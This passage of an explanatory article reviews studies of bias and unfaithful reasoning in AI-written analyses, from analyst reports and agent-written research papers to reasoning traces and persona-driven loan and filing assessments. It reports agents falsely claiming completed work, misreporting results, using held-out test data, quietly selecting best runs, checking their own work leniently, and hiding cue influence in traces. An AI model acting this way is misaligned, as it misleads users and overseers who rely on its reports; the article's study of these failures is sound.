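Together, the two measures show how lopsided the errors were. The share of the total error that comes from targets that were too high is:

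*share from high targets = (1 + mean bias / mean absolute error) / 2*

A share of 50% means the errors balance out, and 100% means no target was too low. The table shows the shares this formula gives for the study's six-month results.

| Report writer | Format | Mean absolute error | Mean bias | Share from high targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | A | 30.2% | +3.6% | 56% |
| OpenAI | A | 27.4% | +4.3% | 58% |
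| Gemini | A | 28.0% | +8.4% | 65% |
| Perplexity | A | 19.1% | +11.0% | 79% |
| Grok | A | 49.3% | +25.1% | 75% |
| Firm B | B | 12.9% | −0.1% | 50% |
| OpenAI | B | 17.3% | +4.1% | 62% |
| Gemini | B | 16.0% | +13.1% | 91% |
| Perplexity | B | 17.5% | +9.3% | 77% |
| Grok | B | 25.3% | 0.0% | 50% |

Most of the agents' errors leaned towards high valuations, and more strongly than the professionals' errors did. This lean was separate from accuracy. Perplexity's targets in Firm A's format were closer to the actual prices than Firm A's own, but they skewed much further upwards. Grok's targets in Firm B's format were inaccurate, with some too high and others too low.

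The lean does not prove motivated reasoning. Each row covers at most 50 reports from the same two quarters, so a few companies could have a large effect. Percentage errors are also lopsided, because a target can be 150% too high but never more than 100% too low. That could explain some of Grok's bias in Firm A's format. The agents may also have learned to be optimistic from published analyst reports.

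The study can't show whether the agents' recommendations matched their figures, because Haque and colleagues derived the recommendations from the target prices. They counted a target at least 10% above the current price as "buy" and one at least 10% below as "sell". GPT-5 graded the reports for coherence on a scale from 1 to 4, and the professionals scored higher than every agent (3.0 against 1.8 to 2.2 in Firm A's format). But the grade covers clear writing and smooth transitions as well as contradictions, so it doesn't measure how often the reports contradict themselves.

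Haque and colleagues also checked claims against the web pages the agents cited. In Firm A's format, the share of claims missing from the cited source ranged from 11.2% for OpenAI to 34.1% for Grok. These rates are far higher than the 1–2% in Luo and colleagues' memos, partly because the two studies measured different things. A claim can be missing from a source without contradicting it. Haque and colleagues' agents also had to find their own sources.

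### Research papers that don't match the work

AI agents that write research papers both run the analysis and describe it, which creates more opportunities for the description to diverge from the analysis. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up projects to 15 of their papers. Nine agents each attempted every project, producing 135 papers along with their code and logs. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times against a list of integrity criteria, which averaged about 18 per paper.

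Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the submissions by Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 passed. A submission had to meet every criterion to pass, but even if 90% of the criteria had been enough, only 31 would have passed, all from the same three agents.

| Failure | Submissions |
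|---|---|
| The paper and the code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper falsely claims that work was completed | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for testing during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the baseline method are misreported | 15 |
| Results typed into the code are presented as computed | 2 |

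A submission can appear in several rows. The exact pass rate also depends on the judge, as the regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed. In this case, the judge was the same model as the best-performing agent.

Neither study tested whether the errors made the agents' results look better, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' breakdown of the official judge's decisions by criterion offers some clues. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether they matched their code, but only 8% of those on honest treatment of the baseline and 5% of those on selective reporting. An agent trying to make its method look good would have reason to weaken the baseline or leave out bad results, so the low failure rates on those two criteria suggest carelessness. This is weak evidence, however, because a judge can easily miss selective reporting if the paper never mentions the unfavourable runs.

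Other evidence does suggest bias. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen at the research group Epoch AI, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew they were doing it. When Owen removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

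Alfaqeeh and colleagues' examples include a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another that reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Both overstate the work, but the category "false claims of completed work" can only contain overstatements. To tell whether the 68 papers in it reveal a bias, we would also need to know how many papers understated what the agent did.

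### How careless checks can produce flattering errors

An agent's errors can favour the conclusion that its work is finished, even if it has no preference about the scientific result. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for completeness against that incomplete schedule. The program reported that all 41 scheduled runs were complete, and the agent kept relying on it although four planned experiments were missing.

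Another run is hard to explain by a simple bias towards good results. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline in one test but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed its efficiency target and performed worse on all three materials used to test transfer. The agent acknowledged these shortfalls and made them the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent gave up on the goal, but an agent determined to present a success would have had good reason to hide the results.

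Instructions can also bias an analysis. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that starts from an existing paper, proposes an improvement and revises the code until it beats the original method, with up to 50 attempts. It used Claude Sonnet 4 for the coding. Suppose none of the changes has any real effect, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The system's paper could then report a winning number that matches the files, but the result would still be misleadingly favourable.

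Miyai and colleagues also list difficulty interpreting results and detecting fabricated descriptions among the risks they encountered. These problems differ from lucky selection. A reviewer could detect a fabricated experiment by checking whether it appears in the logs, but a lucky result does appear there, and the reviewer would have reason to suspect it only after counting the failed attempts.

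### Stable verdicts with changing reasons

Models that judge other work can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict in all four runs for 124 of the 135 submissions. But the runs disagreed on about 10% of the individual integrity criteria, or nearly two per paper. Under the scoring rule, a paper fails if it misses a single criterion, so the judge can replace one reason for failing it with another without changing the verdict.

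Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern when Claude Opus 5.5 judged 52 of the submissions four times each. Claude gave the same rating on individual integrity criteria in all four runs 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but it was less consistent about whether a paper passed (69.2% against 86.5%). Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's ratings more often varied on the criteria that decided the outcome, while GPT-6 Astra's tended to vary on papers that were failing anyway.

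These comparisons measure how often the runs agreed. They don't measure whether the changes made the judge more lenient or more severe, so they can't show bias in either direction. But they show why a lender should record the reasons as well as the verdict. A model might reject the same loan four times but cite the debt ratio twice and the falling margin twice, and a record of the verdicts alone would miss that inconsistency.

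## Does a contradiction point to motivated or unfaithful reasoning?

We can't tell from those investment memos and research papers whether biased analyses contradict themselves more often than unbiased ones, because nobody knew in advance which were biased. Other researchers have created a bias themselves and then looked for contradictions. They may hint at an answer in the prompt, train the model to prefer one, push its internal state towards one or give it a persona. They can also remove the influence and ask again to see roughly what the model would have answered without it. In most of this work, they look for contradictions within a reasoning trace, or between the trace and the answer, rather than within a finished report.

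### Switching answers at the last moment

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested 12 models that can interpret images. They took 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera and made two versions of each, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with a cue pointing to the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint from the user or asterisks marking an option. Others were visual, such as a hint printed on the photo or a thicker box around one object. The effect of a cue is the accuracy gap:

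*accuracy gap = accuracy with a helpful cue − accuracy with a misleading cue*

To rule out chance, they used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the cue made a difference. If a model answers *a* questions correctly only with the helpful cue and *b* questions correctly only with the misleading one, the test statistic is:

*χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)*

For example, if *a* is 20 and *b* is 5, the statistic is 15²/25 = 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

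For the cues that had a significant effect, GPT-4.1 classified each trace by whether the model relied on the cue, dismissed it or never mentioned it, and by whether the trace contained a contradiction, such as a sudden reversal. In one trace with no mention of the cue, a model observed that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

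Contradictions were more common when the cue conflicted with the truth than when it agreed with it. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore suggest treating contradictions as a warning sign when a model doesn't admit to using a cue, but they have not yet shown that this works in practice.

Part of the difference is almost inevitable, because a model that follows a correct hint reaches the same answer that sound reasoning would have. It could follow the hint every time and still write traces consistent with its answers. Similarly, a relationship manager's request for approval could determine the verdict on a healthy borrower without causing any mismatch in the memo.

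A contradictory trace can also be faithful if it states what caused the contradiction. In another example, a model reasoned that a desk could not be closer than a pillow, then wrote that it had been told to follow the hint and chose the desk. In models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, reversals that openly mentioned the cue made up much of the contradictory reasoning for some text cues. Contradictory traces from models without reasoning training more often did not mention the cue.

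Contradictions were a less useful warning sign for visual cues. They appeared less often, even though the models rarely mentioned the subtler cues. In a separate test, the models had to classify celebrities in photos as blond or not blond. The largest Qwen model was right 92% of the time when the photo fitted the usual pattern (blond women and men with other hair colours) and 82% of the time when it didn't. The models almost never acknowledged relying on gender, and again few of their traces contained a contradiction.

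### Biased explanations that hold together

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiments of this kind. In one, they gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)", then asked a new question. The models often chose "(A)" and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, biases like this reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%.

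Turpin and colleagues also found that many of the biased explanations were coherent. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) give examples of a contradictory explanation and a coherent one in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a falling stock of capital goods (such as machinery) or investment tax credits would produce stronger economic growth, after showing it a wrong answer to the same question. In one trace, the model wrote that a falling stock was unlikely to produce growth and that tax credits could, but then chose the falling stock. In another, it argued that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in more efficient technology, and chose the same wrong answer.

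A reader can see that the first trace contradicts itself without knowing any economics. The second is wrong, but its argument supports its answer.

Chua and colleagues counted such cases in 971 traces from MMLU, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They chose MMLU because they couldn't reliably judge the answers themselves but could judge whether each argument was coherent. In the original GPT-3.5, 27.2% of all traces were biased but coherent. About 45% of the 971 traces were biased, but these included traces from two retrained versions of the model, which were probably less biased than the original. If so, at most about 60% of the original model's biased traces were coherent, and the rest contained a contradiction or another obvious logical error.

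That would be a respectable detection rate for a check that uses only the text. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a more capable model may produce a coherent argument more often.

Contradictions also did little to separate faithful traces from unfaithful ones in these experiments, because almost none of the biased traces were faithful, and faithful ones were about as rare among coherent explanations as among contradictory ones. When Chua and colleagues read 1,040 biased answers by hand, they found that GPT-3.5 acknowledged the bias's influence in 4% of cases for two of the biases and never for the others.

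### False premises or an unsupported conclusion

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso created a bias inside the model for *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They used five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Just before a model began its reasoning, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The result, *w*, is a direction in the model's internal state that goes with answering "yes". They then steered the model by adding a multiple of *w* as it wrote each part of its response:

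*new state = old state + α × w*

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". When the researchers pushed models away from their original correct answers, the models often switched to the wrong answer. Equally strong pushes in unrelated directions changed fewer answers.

GPT-5-mini then judged the premises and the conclusion of each wrong trace separately. The table shows the results for a random sample of 200 traces.

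| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 2.5% | 20% |
| At least one premise false | 23.5% | 54% |

In one trace, a model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this false premise to accept an implausible sentence about him. The trace is consistent because the conclusion follows from the premise, so a reader has to know who Messi is to find the error. In another trace, a model worked out from true premises that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the car was the newest, a contradiction a reader can find from the text alone.

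An unsupported conclusion is fairly good evidence of unfaithful reasoning, since an argument for one answer is unlikely to have caused the opposite one. It is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning because it doesn't show what caused the answer. In this experiment, the researchers knew the cause because they had supplied it.

Including the traces with both faults, the conclusion did not follow in 74% of the sample. The hit rate for an ordinary bias is probably much lower. Traces with both faults became more common as the researchers pushed harder, which suggests that strong pushes damaged the models' reasoning in general. One trace included the invented word "choyevness". The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly without affecting the earlier reasoning. The judge was not fully reliable either, as it put 18.5% of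 the same 200 traces in a different category when it classified them again.

Without such a push, bias may enter more often through the premises. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined unfaithful pairs of answers to related questions and found that the facts changed between answers more often than the arguments did. A loan memo could be biased in the same way if the model adds $5m of doubtful costs back to EBITDA and then applies the ceiling correctly. The approval would follow logically from a false premise.

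It is also unclear how far the steering results apply to newer models. The same method barely changed the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained to reason before answering. But *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open models, including some trained to reason, often continued their traces after settling on an answer. Those later steps could contradict the answer without having influenced it.

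### Summaries that override their source

A trace can also contradict the finished output, for example if a model writes that it will report a source accurately and then doesn't. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim. The models would tend to accept one claim (the Earth orbits the Sun) and reject the other (the Sun orbits the Earth). The models had to summarise each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

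All 22 models and training checkpoints were more faithful to claims they agreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when they summarised without reasoning first. The researchers then asked three models to reason before summarising, and a judge model classified their reasoning traces for the documents they would tend to reject.

| What the model did | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
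|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned neutrally and reported the claim | 17.6% | 74.3% | 81.3% |
| Announced that it would correct or flag the claim | 11.8% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Changed the claim without mentioning it in the trace | 3.2% | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| Argued that the source was untrustworthy, then overrode it | 65.1% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Committed to reporting the claim, then overrode it | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

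In the few remaining cases, the model treated the document as fiction or worked out its own answer to the question. Only the last row shows a direct contradiction between the trace and the summary. Zahraei and colleagues put the rate of such contradictions at no more than 0.1%, but their results show 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 when they removed the general instruction to be a helpful assistant. They found none in a further test on 328 real posts containing health misinformation.

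Checking the trace against the summary would therefore have caught almost none of these overrides. Claude usually argued in its trace that the document was misinformation, then wrote a summary consistent with that argument. GPT-4o's trace most often didn't address whether the document was true, so the summary had nothing to contradict. In either case, a reader would need the original document to see that the model had changed the claim.

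The true rate of contradiction may be somewhat higher, because the last category depends on comparing the reasoning with the summary. The researchers told the judge to classify each case from the reasoning alone, without considering whether the summary was faithful.

The overrides are not clear examples of motivated reasoning either. Many of the claims were false, so a model that called a document misinformation may have given its real reason for not reporting it. That reasoning would be faithful even though the summary wasn't what the user asked for. But when Claude reasoned first, it also faithfully reported only 42.4% of the claims it should have agreed with, so the failures weren't limited to false claims.

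### A contradiction without a motive

Barez and colleagues describe a clear case of unfaithful reasoning without any apparent motive. In the trace, a model gives a triangle's longest side as 16 cm but later uses the correct length, 13 cm. The other sides are 5 and 12 cm, so the model gets the right perimeter of 30 cm, although following the trace as written would give 33 cm.

The model must have obtained 13 in a way it didn't write down, so the trace is unfaithful. But the task gave the model no reason to favor a perimeter of 30 other than that it is correct. Barez and colleagues consider a trace with this kind of silent correction partly useful, because the answer is correct even though the reasoning may not be.

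Cox and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could explain both this case and the unsupported conclusions in their own experiment. A model that is confident of its answer before it starts reasoning may do better to keep that answer than to follow a mistake in its trace. Keeping the answer silently corrects the mistake if the answer is right, but contradicts a sound argument if it is wrong. The two traces would have the same structure, so a reader could tell them apart only by knowing the right answer.

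Similarly, a loan memo might misstate the debt ratio as 3.2 but correctly recommend "decline." An internal check would flag the mismatch, and a reviewer should correct the figure.

### Rating motivated reasoning directly

Howe and Carroll used a judge model to rate how motivated the reasoning in a trace was, rather than relying on contradictions. In one of their five settings, they trained Llama 3 8B to choose an immediate reward over a larger, later one, then gave it written principles that favoured the later reward. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and gave more reasons for not following them.

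The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, received the principles, the question and the trace. Its instructions described motivated reasoning and listed signs of it, such as logical jumps and vague statements. It gave each trace a score from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Because the judge had the principles, it could penalise a model for misreading them or playing them down, even if the trace was consistent.

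To test the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 traces on the same scale. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. Of the other four, three differed by two points, and one received a 1 from one rater and a 5 from the other. When Howe and Carroll grouped the scores into two categories, Cohen's kappa was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where they put the middle score. The financial experts who graded GPT-5's flags in the FIND benchmark had a kappa of only 0.31.

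This agreement is encouraging, but all 50 traces came from one setting at one stage of training, and the only human rater was a researcher on the project. The agreement also shows only that the judge and the researcher recognised the same pattern in the text. The rise in scores as training strengthened the model's preference is better evidence that the pattern reflects a motive. But the judge could probably tell from the trace which option the model favoured, so its scores may partly reflect disobedience rather than motivated reasoning.

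The judge missed some cases too. In one, the model chose the immediate reward on the grounds that it might not need the larger one in a year, and the judge rated this fully genuine reasoning. More generally, a plausible rationale can persuade a weaker reader to accept an answer it would otherwise reject.

### How much should a flag change a reviewer's mind?

None of these experiments gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate that a lender could apply to its memos. Most used short questions and small or older models, and a loan memo gives a model far more room to contradict itself or to build a consistent case. In the steering experiment, the researchers classified only traces with a known push and a wrong answer, so there is no false alarm rate.

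The calculation therefore needs assumed numbers. Suppose 10% of reports are biased, and a check flags 30% of the biased reports and 10% of the unbiased ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged report is biased is:

*P(biased | flag) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 25%*

For a report without a flag, it is:

*P(biased | no flag) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.07 / 0.88 ≈ 8%*

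A flag raises the probability of bias from 10% to 25%, which may justify a closer look, but three out of four flagged reports are still unbiased. The absence of a flag lowers the probability only from 10% to 8%, so a consistent memo gives a lender very little evidence that the analysis is unbiased.

False alarms are an even bigger problem when bias is rare. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied social stereotypes in about 125,000 traces from two Qwen3 models. Many questions asked which of two people had done something when the text didn't say, so the right answer was "unknown". Of the several kinds of behaviour that a judge model labelled in the traces, the strongest predictor of a stereotyped wrong answer was "overthinking", where a model repeatedly second-guesses itself or keeps returning to the same options. Overthinking is close to a contradiction, because the model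 may argue for one answer and then another.

Only 0.72% of the answers were wrong in a way that matched the stereotype. The researchers predicted these answers from the behaviour labels and details such as the type of question. The predictions had an AUC of 0.98 (1 is perfect), but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.44. This second measure is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold changes. Random flagging would score about 0.007, so the prediction was about 60 times better than chance by this measure, but on average more than half of its flags were wrong.

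The starting probability also depends on what a reviewer knows about the request. The table covers three starting points, all with the assumed hit rate of 30% and false alarm rate of 10%.

| Share of reports that are biased | Probability of bias after a flag | Probability of bias without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 44% |

The last row might describe memos written after a relationship manager told the model to expect approval. A mismatch in one of those memos would be a strong reason to suspect bias, much as accounting researchers take unusual tone more seriously when managers are about to issue shares. But a memo with no mismatch would still have a 44% chance of being biased, so the lender should review every memo in that group.

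## Which biased analyses contain no contradiction?

A biased analysis can be free of contradictions if the bias enters before the writing starts, through the choice of evidence, definitions or statistical model. If the writer does everything else correctly, the narrative, figures and verdict will agree. Such an analysis may contain no false statements, unlike the traces in which valid reasoning started from false premises.

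### The adjusted loan memo

For example, suppose the $5m of costs that the model could add back to EBITDA came from reorganising the borrower's sales team, and the model treats them as a one-off. Adding them back also raises this year's operating profit from $18.5m to $23.5m, or 11.4% of revenue, close to last year's 12%.

| Part | Original memo | Adjusted memo |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | "Strong momentum" | "Steady growth and broadly stable margins before one-off costs" |
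| Figures | Operating margin 9%; EBITDA $25m; debt-to-EBITDA ratio 4.2 | Adjusted operating margin 11.4%; adjusted EBITDA $30m; debt-to-EBITDA ratio 3.5 |
| Verdict | Approve | Approve |

The adjusted memo passes every internal check. The debt ratio is exactly at the ceiling, the prose describes the figures fairly, and the approval follows from them.

Whether the memo is biased depends on whether the $5m cost will recur. If it won't, adjusted EBITDA is a better guide to the cash the borrower will generate, and many loan agreements allow such adjustments. If the company reorganises something every year, the cost is an ordinary one and the ratio is still 4.2. A reviewer would need several years of accounts to tell which is the case.

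Other definitions could have the same effect. If the lender's policy doesn't specify whether to subtract cash from debt, the AI could subtract a borrower's $17.5m in cash and also get a ratio of 3.5, because (105 − 17.5) / 25 = 3.5.

The one suspicious detail is that $5m is the smallest adjustment that permits approval. The figure in a single memo could match the ceiling by chance, but a lender with thousands of memos could count how many have figures at or just below it, much as accounting researchers count the companies that narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

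### Forwards or backwards?

The model could have reached the adjusted memo from either end. Working forwards, it reviews the borrower's costs, finds $5m that won't recur, calculates a ratio of 3.5 and approves the loan. Working backwards, it starts with the approval, calculates the EBITDA it needs and looks for costs to fill the gap:

*EBITDA needed = 105 / 3.5 = 30*

*adjustment needed = 30 − 25 = 5*

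The finished text is the same in both cases.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* makes this point formally, using small models trained on arithmetic. A typical chain starts with the problem 2 × 9 − 19, continues with the middle step 18 − 19 and ends with the answer 96. (The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) A model could calculate the answer in two ways:

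*stepwise: answer = f(middle step)*

*skip-step: answer = g(problem)*

The two formulas give the same answer for every consistent chain, so a researcher can't tell which one the model uses by reading consistent chains. The researcher can find out by changing the middle step. If 20 − 19 replaces 18 − 19, a stepwise model answers 1, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

In the experiments, models learned to work step by step when few of the middle steps in their training data were wrong, and to skip the middle steps when the share of errors passed a threshold. The models were tiny, so the results can't show how often a commercial model skips its own reasoning, but the logical point holds for a model of any size.

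In the loan example, a reviewer could change the debt to $112m and ask for a new memo. A model working backwards would now need $32m of EBITDA, so it would look for $7m of one-off costs. A model working forwards would still find $5m, calculate a ratio of 3.7 and report that the loan exceeds the ceiling.

### Opposed beliefs, same data

Researchers can test whether a belief can influence an analysis in this way by giving models the same data but different personas, meaning roles or prior beliefs set out in their instructions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did this with a question on which human researchers had already disagreed, whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. In a study by Borjas and Breznau, 42 research teams with a known stance on immigration had analysed the same international survey. Pro-immigration teams tended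 to find that immigration raised support for welfare, while anti-immigration teams tended to find that it lowered it.

Miao and colleagues gave the survey to AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half the agents had a persona that wanted much tougher immigration laws, and the other half had one that wanted much looser laws. The researchers asked every agent for a rigorous analysis and didn't request a particular result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten statistical models, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

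The agents' findings followed their personas. Each finding was an estimate of how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the human teams, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap.

The agents' results also looked more certain. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, so a larger one makes a result look less likely to be due to chance. The gap in z-statistics was 5.7 between the two groups of agents and only 0.6 between the two groups of human teams.

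Miao and colleagues found the same pattern for three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They ran 20 agents per persona on each of the four questions, for a total of 160 analyses. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could easily keep trying.

### Exploration and selection

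Because the agents logged all their work, the researchers could see where the gap came from. It was close to zero in the first round and grew as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, which is bias through exploration. Bias through selection came at the end, when agents tended to choose a main finding closer to their persona's belief than the average result from their last round. Both contributed substantially on all four questions.

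In one example of exploration, two agents found nearly identical negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated the association as evidence. The pro-immigration agent objected that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to control for stable differences between countries. Either response would be reasonable from a human statistician. Across all the logged analyses, that control made a positive result slightly less likely, so the agent may have chosen it as a reason to continue rather than as a known way to get a positive result.

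Definitions mattered more. A researcher can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (recent migration). After adjusting for other choices, Miao and colleagues found that using flows multiplied the odds of a positive result by 5.3, while using stocks multiplied them by 0.11. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using flows were about twice those of the anti-immigration agents. Like the definition of EBITDA in the loan memo, this choice can largely determine the answer before the analysis is written up.

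The researchers then repeated the experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any remaining link with attitudes to welfare was coincidental. The two groups of agents still reached opposed conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 percentage points, or 40% of the gap on the real data. Since the agents had only chance patterns to work with, this gap must have come from the way they searched and selected.

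### What the reviewers saw

GPT-5.4 checked the 160 analyses for methodological errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137 (86%). Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics assessed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 passed by majority. GPT-5.4 passed similar shares of analyses from opposed personas, so a difference in quality doesn't explain the disagreement between them.

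These pass rates need qualification. Before GPT-5.4 reviewed the analyses, another AI agent had fixed problems with how they measured statistical uncertainty. The human reviewers often disagreed, and their agreement was 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 and the human majority reached the same decision on only 28 of the 40 analyses.

The reviewers also worked from summaries of the methods, which listed details such as the sample, definitions and control variables. They didn't read the agents' prose, and the published examples of the summaries leave out the results. The experiment therefore shows that a review of methods can miss this kind of bias, but not how many of the finished reports contained a mismatch.

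### Verdicts that match the estimate

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) comes closer to measuring mismatches, because its agents had to state whether the data supported a hypothesis. The agents worked on three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The researchers ran four models nearly 5,000 times under five sets of instructions. These ranged from describing the hypothesis as probably false to telling agents to maximise the evidence for it and not to mention this in their reports.

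The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two sets of instructions, depending on the dataset. But the verdict contradicted the direction of the agent's own estimate in fewer than 1% of all runs, so a check that compared only the verdict with that direction would have missed almost the entire effect.

A check of the wording might have done better. An AI auditor that read the complete record of each run found overstated conclusions and searches for favourable methods far more often among agents told to seek confirmation. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme instructions, compared with 23% of those with neutral ones. The difference in the agents' verdicts narrowed but didn't disappear when Bertran and colleagues removed the rejected runs.

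Beliefs alone had much less effect in this study. Agents told that the hypothesis was probably false got only modestly different results from agents told that it was true. Bertran and colleagues point out that two large studies of human analysts, one on immigration, also found only weak links between researchers' prior beliefs and their results.

The instructions may explain why Miao and colleagues found a larger effect. Each persona included a belief and an instruction to approach the analysis from that perspective. The prompt for each round began with a reminder to "recall your perspective". The agents also had to run 100 statistical models, which gave them many results to choose from.

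### The same passages, read differently

Bias can also enter when a model selects which parts of a long document to read. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large US companies. They gave each of 12 models a neutral persona and nine investor personas in turn, such as a short seller (who profits when a share price falls).

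For each filing, a model produced an evidence score and a personalised score, each from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The instructions required the evidence score to be independent of any persona. The personalised score and its accompanying recommendation could take the persona into account.

The evidence score still changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was on average 0.74 lower with the short-seller persona than with the neutral persona, but it hardly changed for one of Google's Gemma models. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

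In these first runs, each persona influenced the search for relevant passages, so a short seller and a risk manager could read different parts of the same filing. Asaad and colleagues then used a neutral search to pick up to eight passages from each filing and gave the same ones to every persona. They calculated how much of the effect remained:

*retention = |effect with identical passages| / |effect with persona-based search|*

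For DeepSeek-V3.1 in the short-seller persona, the effect shrank from −0.23 to −0.20, so 87% of it remained. Across the 12 models and four personas in the main comparison, an average of 69% remained, with individual models ranging from 44% to 89%. Most of the effect therefore came from how the models interpreted the evidence, not from which passages they read.

Coca-Cola's report for the third quarter of 2023 had the widest gap in the sample between the short-seller persona and a "long-only" persona, an investor who buys shares and doesn't bet against them. The report disclosed $15.4bn in cash and short-term investments, but also a tax dispute that could cost $5.6bn for the years 2007 to 2009 alone.

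| Same eight passages | Long-only persona | Short-seller persona |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence score | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Recommendation | Buy | Sell |
| Explanation | Strong liquidity; tax dispute manageable | Tax risks are "major red flags"; management may be overoptimistic |

Each explanation fits its own score and recommendation, so a check for internal contradictions would find none in either analysis. The different recommendations are legitimate, since the instructions allowed them to depend on the persona, but the evidence scores should have been the same. A reviewer with the filing might notice that the short seller's explanation leaves out the $15.4bn, but someone who read only the explanation couldn't know that.

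The choice of passages mattered more for Coca-Cola than for most filings. The gap between the two evidence scores was 1.20 when each persona influenced the search and 0.50 when both read the same passages, so only 42% of it remained. Asaad and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in this case to interpretation, but by their figures most of it came from the choice of passages.

The study measures how far a persona moves the score from a neutral analyst's score, which may itself be inaccurate. The neutral analyst could be too optimistic about Coca-Cola, and the short seller could be right.

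The persona's effect on the evidence score typically fell by 73% when Asaad and colleagues described the user as focused on avoiding losses, instead of telling the model that it was a short seller. A lender might therefore get a more neutral memo by writing "the reader is a cautious lender" than "you are a cautious lender". In DeepSeek-V3.1, the remaining effect was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10bn as for those worth more than $50bn. This is a concern for lenders because many borrowers are even smaller.

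### Knowing what the answer is for

A model can produce a slanted analysis without any persona. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, asked GPT-4o-mini to score the sentiment of companies' earnings calls from −1 to 1. They added a sentence to one version of the prompt, explaining that the score would later help predict the company's share returns. This shouldn't have changed the scores, because the words of the call are the same whatever the score is for.

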